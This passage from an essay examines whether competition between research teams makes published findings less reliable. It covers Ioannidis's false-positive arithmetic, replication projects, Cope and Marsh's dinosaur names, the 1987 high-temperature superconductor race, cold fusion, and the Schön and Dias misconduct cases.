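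The calculation assumes that negative results stay unpublished. If all ten teams published, readers could easily tell true ideas from false ones, since a true idea would typically have eight positive results out of ten and a false one usually none or one. The share of positive results that are true also falls to 20 percent only because the calculation counts each idea once, however many teams confirmed it. If every positive result counted separately, the ten teams would have 800 true ones and 500 false ones, so 62 percent would be true, the same as with one team.

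A strict priority rule has much the same effect. If journals publish only new findings, they reject later confirmations of a true idea as well as failed replications of a false one, so readers see a single positive result in both cases.

Replication restores much of the lost reliability. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cases where several teams get positive results. With the same values of R, α and power, an idea with at least three positive results out of ten has about a 90 percent chance of being true. Even one repeat helps a great deal. If a new team tests each of the 501 ideas in the bottom row of the table, it will confirm about 80 of the 100 true ones and 20 of the 401 false ones, so 80 percent of the ideas that pass will be true.

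Unlikely ideas need more replication. Moonesinghe and colleagues calculate that if only one idea in about 10,000 is true, as may happen when geneticists search for the few genes that affect a disease, a finding needs eight positive results out of ten to have a 70 percent chance of being true. Their calculation also assumes that teams report everything they find, since selective reporting can produce a false replication as easily as a false discovery.

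Ioannidis thought some teams in a busy field would be less careful. He argued that timing matters when many teams are competing, so each may hurry to publish its most impressive positive results. He used u for the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive because of how they designed, analysed or presented the study. If u is 10 percent, only 36 percent of a single team's claims in the example are true, about as bad as with four careful teams. Ioannidis listed artificial intelligence among the fields at risk, describing it as an area where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only their "best" results. He also acknowledged that a popular field may attract larger studies and higher standards, which would make its findings more reliable.

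### How far to trust the formula

The 20 percent figure depends heavily on R, which nobody can observe directly. If half the ideas a field tests are true, the share of true claims falls from 94 percent with one team to 71 percent with ten. Critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions pessimistic, according to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular. They agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but said that his model greatly weakened the evidence any study could supply, so it was bound to produce low estimates of how often findings are true. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, said that their methods and results were practically identical to his, and that his equations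 work with any significance threshold.

If the ten teams claimed an effect only when chance would produce such a result less than 0.5 percent of the time, and kept their power at 0.8, 67 percent of their claims would be true instead of 20 percent. But keeping the same power with a stricter threshold requires a larger sample, which a scientist who fears a rival will be reluctant to collect.

The formula also does not account for teams learning from one another. In *Decision-Making in Research Tasks with Sequential Testing*, Pfeiffer, Rand and Dreber (2009) simulated researchers trying to find the order in which three genes activate one another, over seven rounds of error-prone tests. When the simulated researchers chose tests at random, about 26 percent of positive results were false in every round. When they used earlier results to choose the most informative test, the share of false positives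 fell from round to round. People who attempted the same puzzles often chose the most informative tests, and their share of false positives also fell.

A field can correct itself if its members see each other's results. Rivals in a priority race often keep their work secret until they publish, so the formula describes the period before the first announcement better than the years after it.

### What replication projects found

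The Open Science Collaboration, a network of psychologists, repeated 100 studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97 percent had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

Some findings in the most prestigious journals also fail to replicate. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, using samples about five times as large on average. They found a significant effect in the same direction for 13 of the 21, or 62 percent. The effects in the repeated experiments were again about half the original size on average, as one would expect if small samples and a significance threshold had exaggerated the original results.

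The newest and largest project is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which tried to replicate 274 findings from business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. About half held up, with similar rates across fields, according to Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*. Psychology had drawn most of the criticism since 2015, but in this project it did no worse than the other fields.

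A finding that fails to replicate may still be true. SCORE used thirteen methods to judge replication success, but *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for any of the methods to be conclusive. Combining the two studies and correcting for likely bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's, so many of the original claims may have exaggerated real effects.

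Other projects have checked published work without collecting new data. Balazs Aczel and colleagues asked over 450 researchers to reanalyse the data behind 100 papers. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises their findings: 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but the average effect shrank from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Independent teams fully reproduced the results of 58 percent when they started from the final dataset, but of only 28 percent when they started from the raw data. The problems usually arose in preparing the data, such as deciding which participants to exclude.

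These projects measured how often findings failed to replicate, but they did not compare findings that rivals were pursuing with findings that they were not, so they do not show that rivalry caused the failures. The cause cannot be inferred from the failure rate either, because different conditions can produce the same rate. In the earlier example, one team tests each idea and one idea in eleven is true. If another team with the same power repeated that field's 130 positive claims, it would confirm 51 percent of them, which is close to SCORE's result, even though the field has no rivals and no careless researchers. A field with ten teams testing every idea would have the same confirmation rate if about four in ten of its ideas were true.

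### Popular proteins, small studies and early studies

To learn whether competition makes findings less reliable, we need to know whether they are less reliable where competition is greater. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009) tested this on yeast research in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*. Biologists have published thousands of small experiments on which yeast proteins interact. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann used software to collect more than 60,000 statements about more than 30,000 different interactions from the titles and abstracts of papers. They measured a protein's popularity by how often it appeared in the literature.

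They checked the statements against high-throughput experiments, which test nearly all possible interactions at once. The results of these experiments contain many errors and miss whole types of interaction, so they confirmed only about 17 percent of the statements. But their error rate does not depend on how popular a protein is, so they allow a fair comparison between popular and obscure proteins.

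Pfeiffer and Hoffmann made the comparison in two ways. First they counted every published statement separately, to see whether individual results about popular proteins were less reliable. Then they counted each interaction once if anyone had reported it, which also captures the lucky results that accumulate when many teams test the same thing. The two counts correspond, respectively, to the 62 percent and 20 percent in the example of the ten teams.

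Both counts showed lower reliability for popular proteins, but the effect was about ten times as large when each interaction counted once. If one pair of proteins were ten times as popular as another, then by Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's estimates the odds of confirmation would be about 9 percent lower for an individual statement about the popular pair, and about 60 percent lower for an interaction reported at least once. Repeated testing therefore seems to have reduced reliability far more here than poorer individual studies did. The difference may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the effect on individual statements was about four times as large in a smaller collection that experts had extracted from papers by hand.

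Popular proteins may also have more real interactions that occur only in special conditions, which the high-throughput experiments would miss. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that this could explain part of the pattern. In addition, a protein can be popular without teams racing to publish on it. Many teams may have studied a famous protein one after another over several decades without fearing a rival, and their lucky results would still have accumulated.

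Daniele Fanelli, Rodrigo Costas and John Ioannidis (2017) looked for signs of bias across science. They drew a large random sample of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on the same question, and examined which kinds of study reported larger effects. The biases were fairly small overall and varied widely between fields. Small studies, early studies and highly cited studies tended to overestimate effects. But the researchers found little link between pressure to publish and bias, and scientists who published a lot were not generally more prone to exaggerate.

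The inflated effects in small studies fit the arithmetic of the 25 students. We should also expect inflated effects in early studies if the first team to get a striking result publishes it and later teams find something more ordinary. But early effects can be inflated without a race, since the first study of a question is often a small trial run, and other researchers take up the question only if the first result was striking.

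The weak link between exaggeration and pressure to publish counts against the common view that scientists exaggerate because their careers depend on publishing. It is weaker evidence about races to be first, which create a different pressure. To separate the two, researchers would need to know who was working on the same question at the same time. The Protein Data Bank records this for protein structures, but psychology journals don't list the teams that tested an idea and found nothing.

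## Names given too soon: Cope, Marsh and the dinosaurs

Zoologists keep better records of their claims than psychologists do. Every species name has an author, a publication date and a type specimen, the particular animal or fossil that the name belongs to. Later researchers can re-examine that specimen and decide whether the name was justified, so they can count how many of a scientist's names survived, even for Cope and Marsh, who died in the 1890s.

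Edward Drinker Cope of Philadelphia and Othniel Charles Marsh of Yale fought over American fossils from about 1870 until Cope's death in 1897, in a feud now known as the Bone Wars. Both announced new species from scraps of evidence, but so did most palaeontologists of their time. The usual moral is nevertheless that rivalry made the two men careless. Cañon City's *Naming Confusion*, a local history of the Colorado quarries that supplied Cope, attributes their reliance on scraps to desperation to outdo each other.

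### What it takes to claim a name

A species name has two parts, the genus and then the species, as in *Uintatherium anceps*. If two scientists name the same animal, the older name generally wins, provided its author published it according to the rules. In the 1870s, a few lines in print about a specimen were enough to establish a name. Darwin had complained about the same thing in the naming of barnacles.

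A palaeontologist in 1872 had much less to gain from working longer than Hill and Stein's crystallographer, for whom a better structure is worth more. A hasty description secured credit for a name just as well as a careful one, so it made sense to publish as soon as the bones were out of the ground.

A name can fail in two main ways. Later researchers may decide that it duplicates an older name, so they call it a synonym and drop it. Or they may find that the type specimen is too poor to show what animal it came from, which makes the name a *nomen dubium*, or doubtful name. In both cases, someone other than the person who gave the name has to find the specimen and compare it with everything similar.

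The small two-legged plant-eating dinosaurs of the Morrison Formation, a body of Jurassic rock in the western United States, show how long it can take to correct names given too soon. Marsh first described them, briefly, in the 1870s from very incomplete fossils. According to *Enigmacursor mollyborthwickae, a neornithischian dinosaur from the Upper Jurassic Morrison Formation* (2025), later palaeontologists tried to rescue his names by merging them, replacing them and assigning better fossils to them. About 150 years after Marsh began publishing the names, a re-examination concluded that none of the type specimens was adequate and that all the names should be set aside.

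### The wrong end of Elasmosaurus

The most famous mistake of the feud was in a reconstruction, not a name. Cope put the head of *Elasmosaurus*, an extinct marine reptile, on the end of its tail. According to Johnson (2012), in *Benchmarks: March 1, 1872*, Marsh pointed out the error in 1869 and Cope's adviser confirmed it. Cope then tried to buy back every copy of the paper, while Marsh kept his own copies available. Other accounts credit Joseph Leidy, the anatomist who had taught Cope, with the correction and date it to 1870.

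Either way, the error lasted two years at most, because one skeleton was enough to reveal it. The mistake helped to cause the feud between Cope and Marsh, but is very unlikely to have resulted from it, since the two had been on fairly good terms until then. The feud also exposed Cope's work to closer checking. Marsh collected Cope's errors for years, according to American Heritage's *Professor Cope Vs. Professor Marsh*.

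### Six names in one summer

The contest over the uintatheres is a much better example of rivalry doing damage. Uintatheres were plant-eating mammals about the size of a rhinoceros, with sabre-like teeth and knobs of bone on their skulls. In the summer of 1872 Leidy, Cope and Marsh were all collecting them in Wyoming. All three wanted to name the same animals, and only the first name would count, so this was a priority race.

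Leidy was the least quarrelsome of the three, but he saw that he had to be quick. He published the name *Uintatherium* for a skull and some limb bones before he got home. He also named *Uintamastix* from a tooth, without realising that it came from the same kind of animal. Eighteen days after *Uintatherium* appeared, Cope and Marsh began publishing their own genera, with Cope naming *Loxolophodon* and *Eobasileus* and Marsh naming *Tinoceras* and *Dinoceras*.

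Cope sent his names by telegram to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. They arrived garbled, with *Loxolophodon* as "Lefalophodon", and the secretary told members that the correct spellings would have to wait until Cope returned. Marsh preferred pamphlets and recorded the date he distributed each one. Scientific American's *The Battle for the Bone Wars Beasts*, which draws on a history by Keith Thomson, describes the detailed study of the animals as an afterthought. Even so, Cope and Marsh each produced sixteen articles on uintatheres that year.

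The argument soon shifted from anatomy to dates. The naming of *Loxolophodon* could be dated to when Cope sent the telegram, when it arrived, when somebody read his paper aloud or when the printed version reached his rivals. Marsh accused him of falsifying dates. The society met to discuss the question but could not settle it. Cope had already learned that year how much print mattered. He presented a fossil flying reptile to the same society on 1 March, but Marsh published on the animal on 7 March, and Cope did not distribute his own paper until after 12 March.

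Cope gave up naming species by telegram. Palaeontologists eventually kept Leidy's *Uintatherium* because it was the oldest genus name. In 1876 the English anatomist William Henry Flower proposed merging all the rival genera into it, but nobody re-examined the fossils thoroughly until Walter Wheeler did in 1961, 89 years after the race. Palaeontologists now put most of the competing names into a single species, *Uintatherium anceps*. Marsh coined the name *anceps* in 1871 for a partial skeleton that he assigned to a different genus. Cope's *Eobasileus* remains a separate genus.

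Haste explains the names of 1872 fairly well, but not the further species, about a dozen, that Marsh named in 1885. By then he had been studying the animals for over a decade and was producing a huge monograph on them. Later workers have merged almost all of the 1885 species into *Uintatherium anceps* too. Marsh may still have wanted to outdo Cope, but he wasn't short of time. He seems to have treated small differences between skulls as differences between species.

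### Was Brontosaurus a mistake?

Marsh named *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903, 24 years later, the American palaeontologist Elmer Riggs concluded that the two belonged to the same genus, so the older name took precedence. Johnson calls the duplicate perhaps the feud's most famous mishap.

The case of *Apatosaurus* and *Brontosaurus* is a poor example of a race. Marsh coined both names, and he could not beat Cope to an animal by naming it a second time, although he could lengthen his list of names. He also renamed his own animals in some less disputed cases. For example, he gave the name *Brontosaurus amplus* to a skeleton from the same Wyoming quarry as the original *Brontosaurus*, and later researchers assigned both skeletons to one species.

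The status of *Brontosaurus* has also changed. In *A specimen-level phylogenetic analysis and taxonomic revision of Diplodocidae*, Tschopp, Mateus and Benson (2015) compared individual skeletons from across the family, including almost every type specimen, using 477 anatomical features. They then applied numerical rules for how different two groups must be to count as separate genera. *Brontosaurus* is distinct from *Apatosaurus* under those rules, so Marsh may have been right to name it as a separate genus in 1879. But the threshold is partly a convention, and another palaeontologist could set it higher. A name can therefore be rejected because its author made a mistake or only because later researchers chose a different threshold.

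### How often everyone else's names failed

The palaeontologist Michael Benton compiled a database of every dinosaur species named between 1824 and 2004, about 1,400 in all. Marsh named the most. Benton (2010), in *Naming Dinosaur Species*, credits him with 98 species (80 ordinary dinosaurs and 18 prehistoric birds), 35 of which are still accepted. Cope named 64, of which only 9 are still accepted, according to Corbyn, in *Top dinosaur hunters are worst at naming*.

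Other counts differ. Johnson credits Marsh with 86 species and Cope with 56, while Huntington (2006) credits the two men with 136 between them. The total depends partly on whether birds count, and the definition of a dinosaur has changed since the 1870s.

Corbyn also reports totals for the 23 authors who named more than ten species each, and for everyone else. Taking Cope and Marsh out of the first group gives a fair comparison:

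| Author | Species named | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cope | 64 | 14% |
| Marsh | 98 | 36% |
| The 21 other most prolific authors | 503 | 46% |
| All remaining authors | 735 | 60% |

Of the dinosaur names Cope and Marsh gave, 73 percent have failed, compared with 46 percent of everyone else's. The difference suggests that their feud did harm, but dinosaur names often fail even without a feud.

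The names of fossil mammals are not much more reliable than those of dinosaurs. In 2002 John Alroy found that palaeontologists had rejected 31 percent of the names given to North American fossil mammals. According to the University of Bristol's summary of Benton's research, he then estimated that the true failure rate was about 50 percent, because many bad names had not yet been checked. *Skeletons in the Closet*, an earlier conference abstract, describes his method, which uses the rate x at which palaeontologists reject accepted names each year and the rate y at which they restore rejected ones. In the long run the accepted share settles at y/(x + y). If palaeontologists reject 1 percent of accepted names a year and restore 1 percent of rejected ones, the accepted share settles at half. Benton and a colleague later corrected an error in the method, so the 50 percent figure is best treated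 as rough.

### Rivalry, bad fossils or a habit of splitting

Researchers have had more than a century to find names given by Cope and Marsh invalid. The University of Bristol's *Who named most new dinosaur species?* gives an average success rate of 35 percent for the most prolific dinosaur namers active before 1950, and 77 percent for those still living when Benton did his study. Marsh's 36 percent is therefore ordinary for his period, though it would be no higher than 29 percent without the birds he named. Cope's 14 percent is poor even for that period.

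The quality of the fossils mattered even more. The University of Bristol's *Fossil quality and naming dinosaurs* sorts type specimens into good ones, with at least half a skull or skeleton, and poor ones, which range from a single tooth to a handful of loose bones. Of the 829 species names based on poor specimens, 70 percent have failed, compared with 25 percent of the 572 based on good ones. A palaeontologist who named species only from poor specimens would expect about 30 percent of the names to survive. The combined survival rate for Cope and Marsh's names was 27 percent.

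This comparison has the same weakness as matching protein structures by resolution. Rivalry may be why Cope and Marsh named dinosaurs from scraps instead of waiting for better skeletons. If so, adjusting for fossil quality would hide the harm the rivalry did. But they were following the custom of their time. Until 1960, palaeontologists based more new dinosaur species on poor specimens than on good ones. Leidy had named *Troodon* from a tooth in 1856, well before the feud. *Pelvic and hindlimb osteology and ontogeny of a troodontid* (2026) reports that a proposal to give the name a better type specimen is still under review.

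People with no part in the feud have done just as badly. Friedrich von Huene, a German palaeontologist, published his first dinosaur paper in the year Cope died and went on to name 71 species. *How to find a dinosaur, and the role of synonymy in biodiversity studies* (Benton, 2008) puts the success rates of Marsh, von Huene and Cope between 14 and 29 percent. The entomologist Thomas Casey did no better with living animals, where broken fossils are not a problem. He named many North American ground beetles, and *Catalogue of Geadephaga (Coleoptera, Adephaga) of America, north of Mexico* finds that only 13.1 percent of those later workers have re-examined are valid.

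Benton's explanation is that prolific authors tend to be "splitters", who see a new species where others see variation between individuals or sexes. He found that they did worse even after he allowed for when they worked, how good their fossils were and how heavily others had revised their names. The important difference was between people who had named one dinosaur and people who had named two or more, and naming two dinosaurs doesn't clearly show that someone was in a race. Benton also suggested to Corbyn that dedicated dinosaur hunters may have wanted the prestige and funding that new species bring, but those rewards for naming many species would tempt even a palaeontologist with no rivals.

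The two men's records also differ too much for rivalry alone to explain them. They competed during the same decades and often dug in the same rocks, yet Marsh's names have survived about two and a half times as often as Cope's. Marsh was slow and methodical and could afford to hire many diggers. Cope published 1,395 titles, on subjects as varied as fishes and feminism.

The feud probably did the most harm to dinosaur names in Cope's work on Colorado dinosaurs. Nearly all the species he named from the quarries near Cañon City turned out to have names already. The University of Bristol's *All those names…* points out that most failed dinosaur names were given to inadequate fossils, rather than to animals that already had names. Duplicates would be expected if two people were hurriedly naming animals from the same rocks without comparing notes, although at least one of Cope's names duplicated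 another of his own.

### What survived

Huntington writes that scientists knew of only nine North American dinosaur species before Cope and Marsh began. The two men added genera including *Allosaurus*, *Stegosaurus*, *Triceratops* and *Diplodocus*. Both spent private fortunes on their expeditions, and probably neither would have dug so much without the other to compete with.

Marsh's best work depended less on speed. He patiently assembled more than thirty specimens that traced the evolution of the horse, and in 1880 he published a monograph on extinct birds with teeth. Darwin wrote to him that this work and his other American fossils were "the best support to the theory of evolution" in twenty years.

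Mistaken names are much harder to correct when the original evidence is damaged or lost. Tschopp and colleagues could re-examine *Brontosaurus* because Marsh's skeletons were still at Yale. But many early collectors left no field notes or quarry maps, and the original *Apatosaurus* skeleton got mixed up with another during collection and shipping, so it is now difficult to tell which bones belong to which animal. The type specimen of one of Cope's giant dinosaurs is missing. Marsh reportedly had a fossil site blown up to keep it from Cope, and any fossils lost there can't be used to revise names.

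## Announcing before checking: superconductors and cold fusion

A specialist must examine one particular fossil to check a doubtful dinosaur name, so a bad name can last a century. Many claims in physics concern materials or devices that other laboratories can make, so rivals may test the claims within days of an announcement. Of five famous cases since 1987, one was a true discovery, two were mistakes and two were frauds.

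Haste, error and fraud are easy to confuse. Researchers are hasty when they announce a result before doing a check they could have done. They make an honest error when they claim something false that they believe, and they commit fraud when they claim something they know their data do not support. A hasty claim can still be true, and careful researchers can make honest errors. Fear of a rival can explain haste, but it does not explain why anyone would invent data.

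### What a superconductor must do

A superconductor cooled below its critical temperature carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields from its interior. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the loss of resistance in 1911, in mercury at about 4 kelvin (K), or 4 degrees above absolute zero. Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld discovered the expulsion of magnetic fields, known as the Meissner effect, in 1933.

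Higher critical temperatures make superconductors cheaper to use. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K, and a warm room is about 295 K. The record critical temperature at ordinary pressure is now 151 K, in a mercury-based compound.

To measure resistance, physicists pass a current through a sample as it cools and record the voltage. A sudden drop suggests superconductivity, but a bad electrical contact or a change in an impurity can also cause one. The April 1987 Physics Today article *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* mentions several such false alarms.

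A convincing claim needs both tests. The magnetic test is stronger, and it also shows how much of the sample is superconducting. Magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. A perfect superconductor in a weak field has a susceptibility of −1, while copper, which repels magnets very weakly, has about −0.00001. A reading of −0.2 would suggest that roughly a fifth of the sample is superconducting.

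### The race of 1987

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory were not racing anyone when they made the discovery that started the race. Most physicists had given up looking for higher critical temperatures, and the record had stood at about 23 K since 1973. According to Time's *Superconductors!*, they saw signs of superconductivity at 35 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper, but they knew of hasty claims that nobody could reproduce and repeated their experiments before submitting a paper in April 1986. They had no equipment for the magnetic test, so they put "possible" in the title. Garisto (2023) recounts that they made the magnetic measurements in September and that a Tokyo group corroborated the result in late November.

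After that, researchers hurried. Jim Ashburn, a graduate student at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, later told the university he had been scared to say anything over the phone. His supervisor, Maw-Kuen Wu, was working with Paul Chu of the University of Houston.

Chu came close to publishing a result that he could not repeat. On 12 January 1987 one of his samples showed a magnetic sign of superconductivity at up to 96 K, but it had vanished by the next day. After two weeks of failed attempts to get it back, he began writing a paper so that better-equipped groups could take over, as Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, recall. He had drafted half of it when Wu rang on 29 January to say that a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen had lost its resistance above 77 K. This one was stable. (The vanished signal was probably real too,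 since X-ray data from the sample later matched a known superconductor.)

The team checked its result more thoroughly than its pace suggests. According to Riordon, in *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, Wu's students had made a second sample in case an impurity had caused the effect in the first. The Houston group repeated the resistance measurement and saw the Meissner effect. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no stake in the claim, independently confirmed the magnetic result.

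Chu drafted two papers in less than 24 hours and sent them to *Physical Review Letters* on 5 February. The journal accepted them on 11 February, the National Science Foundation announced the discovery on 16 February, and the papers appeared on 2 March. The team had not yet worked out which substance in its greenish mixture was the superconductor, but the title described the material as a "mixed phase" system.

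Chu kept the recipe secret until publication. He told Physics Today at the time that his patent attorney had recommended this. In their later account, Chu and colleagues say that he also asked the journal's editor not to let anyone release or test the information before publication, to give the team more time to correct possible mistakes. Both reasons may be true. The announcement gave a temperature but not the recipe, so readers could not test the claim until the paper was published.

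The manuscripts also named the wrong element, ytterbium (Yb) instead of yttrium (Y), which Chu corrected shortly before publication. Meanwhile, a rumour about ytterbium had reached other laboratories. Chu called the mistake a typing error, but some rivals suspected it was meant to mislead anyone who saw a leaked copy. Both explanations are plausible, since the paper was drafted overnight and people in the race feared leaks, and the mistake alone is not enough to tell which is right. Ytterbium also turned out to work, so the false lead was not a dead end.

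Confirmation took nine days. On 25 February the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* reported superconductivity in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper. Researchers at Bell Communications Research in New Jersey had made samples from those elements on 3 January, before Wu's discovery, but magnetic measurements had suggested that such an oxide was unlikely to superconduct. They now measured the resistance, and two of the five samples became superconducting at 91 K. *Physical Review Letters* received their paper two days later.

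When Paul Grant of IBM saw the first data, he thought the material would be hard to reproduce, but he reproduced it within 48 hours. By contrast, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Wins Long-Running Patent Battle over High-Tc Superconductor* (2000), the US Patent Office spent a dozen years reviewing the laboratory records of four contenders before deciding that Bell Labs had isolated the superconducting compound first.

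Rivalry explains the overnight drafting and much of the secrecy, but it did not make the main claim false. It may have done more harm by causing researchers to overlook other results. In the summer of 1987, two groups reported a bismuth compound that became superconducting at only 8 K. Chu wrote "exciting, more study needed!" on their preprints but did nothing, because everyone was chasing higher temperatures. A related bismuth compound later proved to be superconducting at 110 K. Chu and colleagues think that closer attention could have led to that discovery at least half a year earlier.

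### An error made while protecting priority

The same excitement led to a false result in 1988. In *A Case Study of a Scientific Blunder*, Lederer (2020) describes a theorist in Tokyo, whom he calls X, who admired Philip Anderson's new theory of the superconductors. The theory predicted that at low temperatures their heat capacity would include a term proportional to temperature, γT, where γ is a constant for each material. In ordinary superconductors γ is zero, so a sizeable γ would be striking support for Anderson's theory.

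X urged groups in Hokkaido and Hiroshima to measure it. Neither had a clear result when he visited, but three weeks later the Hokkaido group faxed him a graph in which γ rose just where superconductivity began. Two days later, he heard that the head of the Hiroshima group was claiming the same finding. X feared that Hiroshima would take the credit and thought it only fair to get Hokkaido's paper out quickly.

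The graph had no error bars. This worried X until a second laboratory appeared to agree. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper two weeks after receiving it. Barely two months later, measurements on a related superconductor with a more reliable composition showed no γT term. Lederer suspects that the Hiroshima group never had the result it claimed.

The rival's claim created the deadline and also looked like independent confirmation, which made the missing check seem unnecessary. Agreement between two laboratories is strong evidence only if each would have been just as ready to report disagreement. But the story rests on one side's recollections three decades later, and the suspicion about Hiroshima is a guess. Rivalry also doesn't explain why X found the graph so convincing. Lederer attributes that partly to X's admiration for Anderson and the beauty of the theory.

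### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the stars, at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. They measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

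Greene's *Is Quality a Casualty in the Race to Publish?* describes an earlier case of publicity ahead of a paper, in which most scientists learned of a superconductivity result from IBM through newspapers six weeks before the journal published the details. Fleischmann and Pons also had a rival. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was looking for neutrons from similar equipment and had reviewed one of their funding proposals. The two sides had agreed to submit papers to *Nature* together on 24 March, but Utah held its press conference the day before.

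Pons and Fleischmann were only partly pursuing the same result as Jones. He claimed to have found a small number of neutrons and no useful heat, so his paper would not have undermined their claim to a new source of energy. But it could have weakened their priority for fusion in palladium, and their university also had to consider patents.

The full paper, published in an electrochemistry journal that April, showed signs of hurry. It left out a co-author, the student Marvin Hawkins, whose name the journal added later. It also reported no comparison with a cell of ordinary water, an obvious test of whether deuterium caused the heat.

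The most specific evidence for fusion was a gamma-ray spectrum. About half of deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron. If a hydrogen nucleus in the surrounding water captures the neutron, it emits a gamma ray of 2.22 million electronvolts (MeV). Fleischmann and Pons published a spectrum with a peak at about that energy.

Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in May that the peak could not be a real gamma-ray peak at 2.22 MeV. Some gamma rays leave only part of their energy in a detector, so a real peak at that energy comes with a shoulder that ends at about 1.99 MeV. The published spectrum had no shoulder there. The peak was also narrower than the detector could have recorded, and a fuller spectrum shown on television suggested that it lay near 2.5 MeV. The most likely explanation was an instrumental fault.

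A simpler problem was that the cell reportedly emitted far too few neutrons for deuterium fusion to explain the heat. Each fusion of two deuterium nuclei releases about 3.7 MeV on average, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. Half of those release a neutron, so the cell should have emitted more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands. They recognised the gap and proposed that some unknown nuclear process produced most of the heat.

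At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, several groups reported that they had looked for the effect and failed to find it. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive. Some critics suspected deliberate misconduct rather than carelessness in the handling of the gamma-ray peak, but no inquiry found fraud.

Competition with Jones explains the date of the announcement well, and probably some of the missing checks. It doesn't explain why two experienced chemists misread heat measurements they had begun years earlier, or why they stood by them after the race was over. The state of Utah opened a National Cold Fusion Institute that August, and it stayed open until June 1991.

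### Jan Hendrik Schön

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a series of striking results on electronic devices around 2000. In November 2000 he reported that crystals of carbon-60, a molecule shaped like a football, became superconducting at 52 K when an electric field drew extra charge to their surface. In 2001 he reported superconductivity at 117 K in a modified version.

Researchers at other laboratories tried to build similar devices and failed. Many assumed that their crystals were worse than Schön's, or that they could not match the insulating layer he said he had deposited with a machine in Germany.

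In the spring of 2002 the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs of supposedly different devices were identical, down to the noise. Noise is random, so two experiments should never produce the same pattern. Bell Labs appointed a committee of outside scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. Their report in September 2002 found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, had deleted most of his original data, and could not produce a working device. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct.

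The first superconductivity claim had stood for 22 months. Fear of being scooped doesn't explain the claim well, since nobody else seems to have been close to the same result. But competition may have helped the fraud last, because researchers who believed they were behind had good reason to keep trying to catch up and little to gain from publishing their failed attempts.

### Ranga Dias

In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen was superconducting at 15 °C. This would have been the first room-temperature superconductor, although it needed a pressure of 267 gigapascals, more than 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Few laboratories can reach such pressures, and they do so by squeezing a speck of material between two diamonds.

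Dias's students received the manuscript at 5.13 p.m. on 21 July 2020, and he submitted it at 8.26 p.m. that evening, according to e-mails described in *Superconductivity scandal* (2024). The students say Dias told them that he had collected the crucial data before he came to Rochester. If so, he would have had years to show it to somebody. Whatever the reason for the short deadline, it left his co-authors almost no chance to check the paper.

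Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, thought the magnetic data looked suspicious and asked for the original measurements. Dias and his co-author Ashkan Salamat took more than a year to post them, according to *Superconductivity debunker*, a profile of the physicist James Hamlin, who also examined the work. Hirsch and another physicist, Dirk van der Marel, concluded that the data had been processed unconventionally at best and manipulated at worst. Dias and Salamat replied that the critics had misunderstood their method. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, 23 months after publication, over the objections of all its authors, Scientific American reported.

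Less than six months later, Dias announced another room-temperature superconductor, this time made of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen. It needed only about 1 gigapascal of pressure, which many more laboratories can produce. Within weeks, Chinese researchers reported that a similar material showed no superconductivity.

That did not settle the matter, because nobody could be sure that the two materials were the same. Asked about samples, Dias told Physics Magazine (2023) that his team was "open to the discussion of collaborating". The decisive objection came from eight of the paper's eleven authors, who asked *Nature* to retract it, citing alleged data manipulation, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *Room Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* (2023). By then it was known that the paper's plot of electrical resistance did not match the description in the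 text. *Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November 2023, eight months after publication.

Two early investigations by the University of Rochester found no wrongdoing by Dias. A later one, by outside scientists, concluded in 2024 that he had committed research misconduct. He denied it, and by November 2024 the university no longer employed him.

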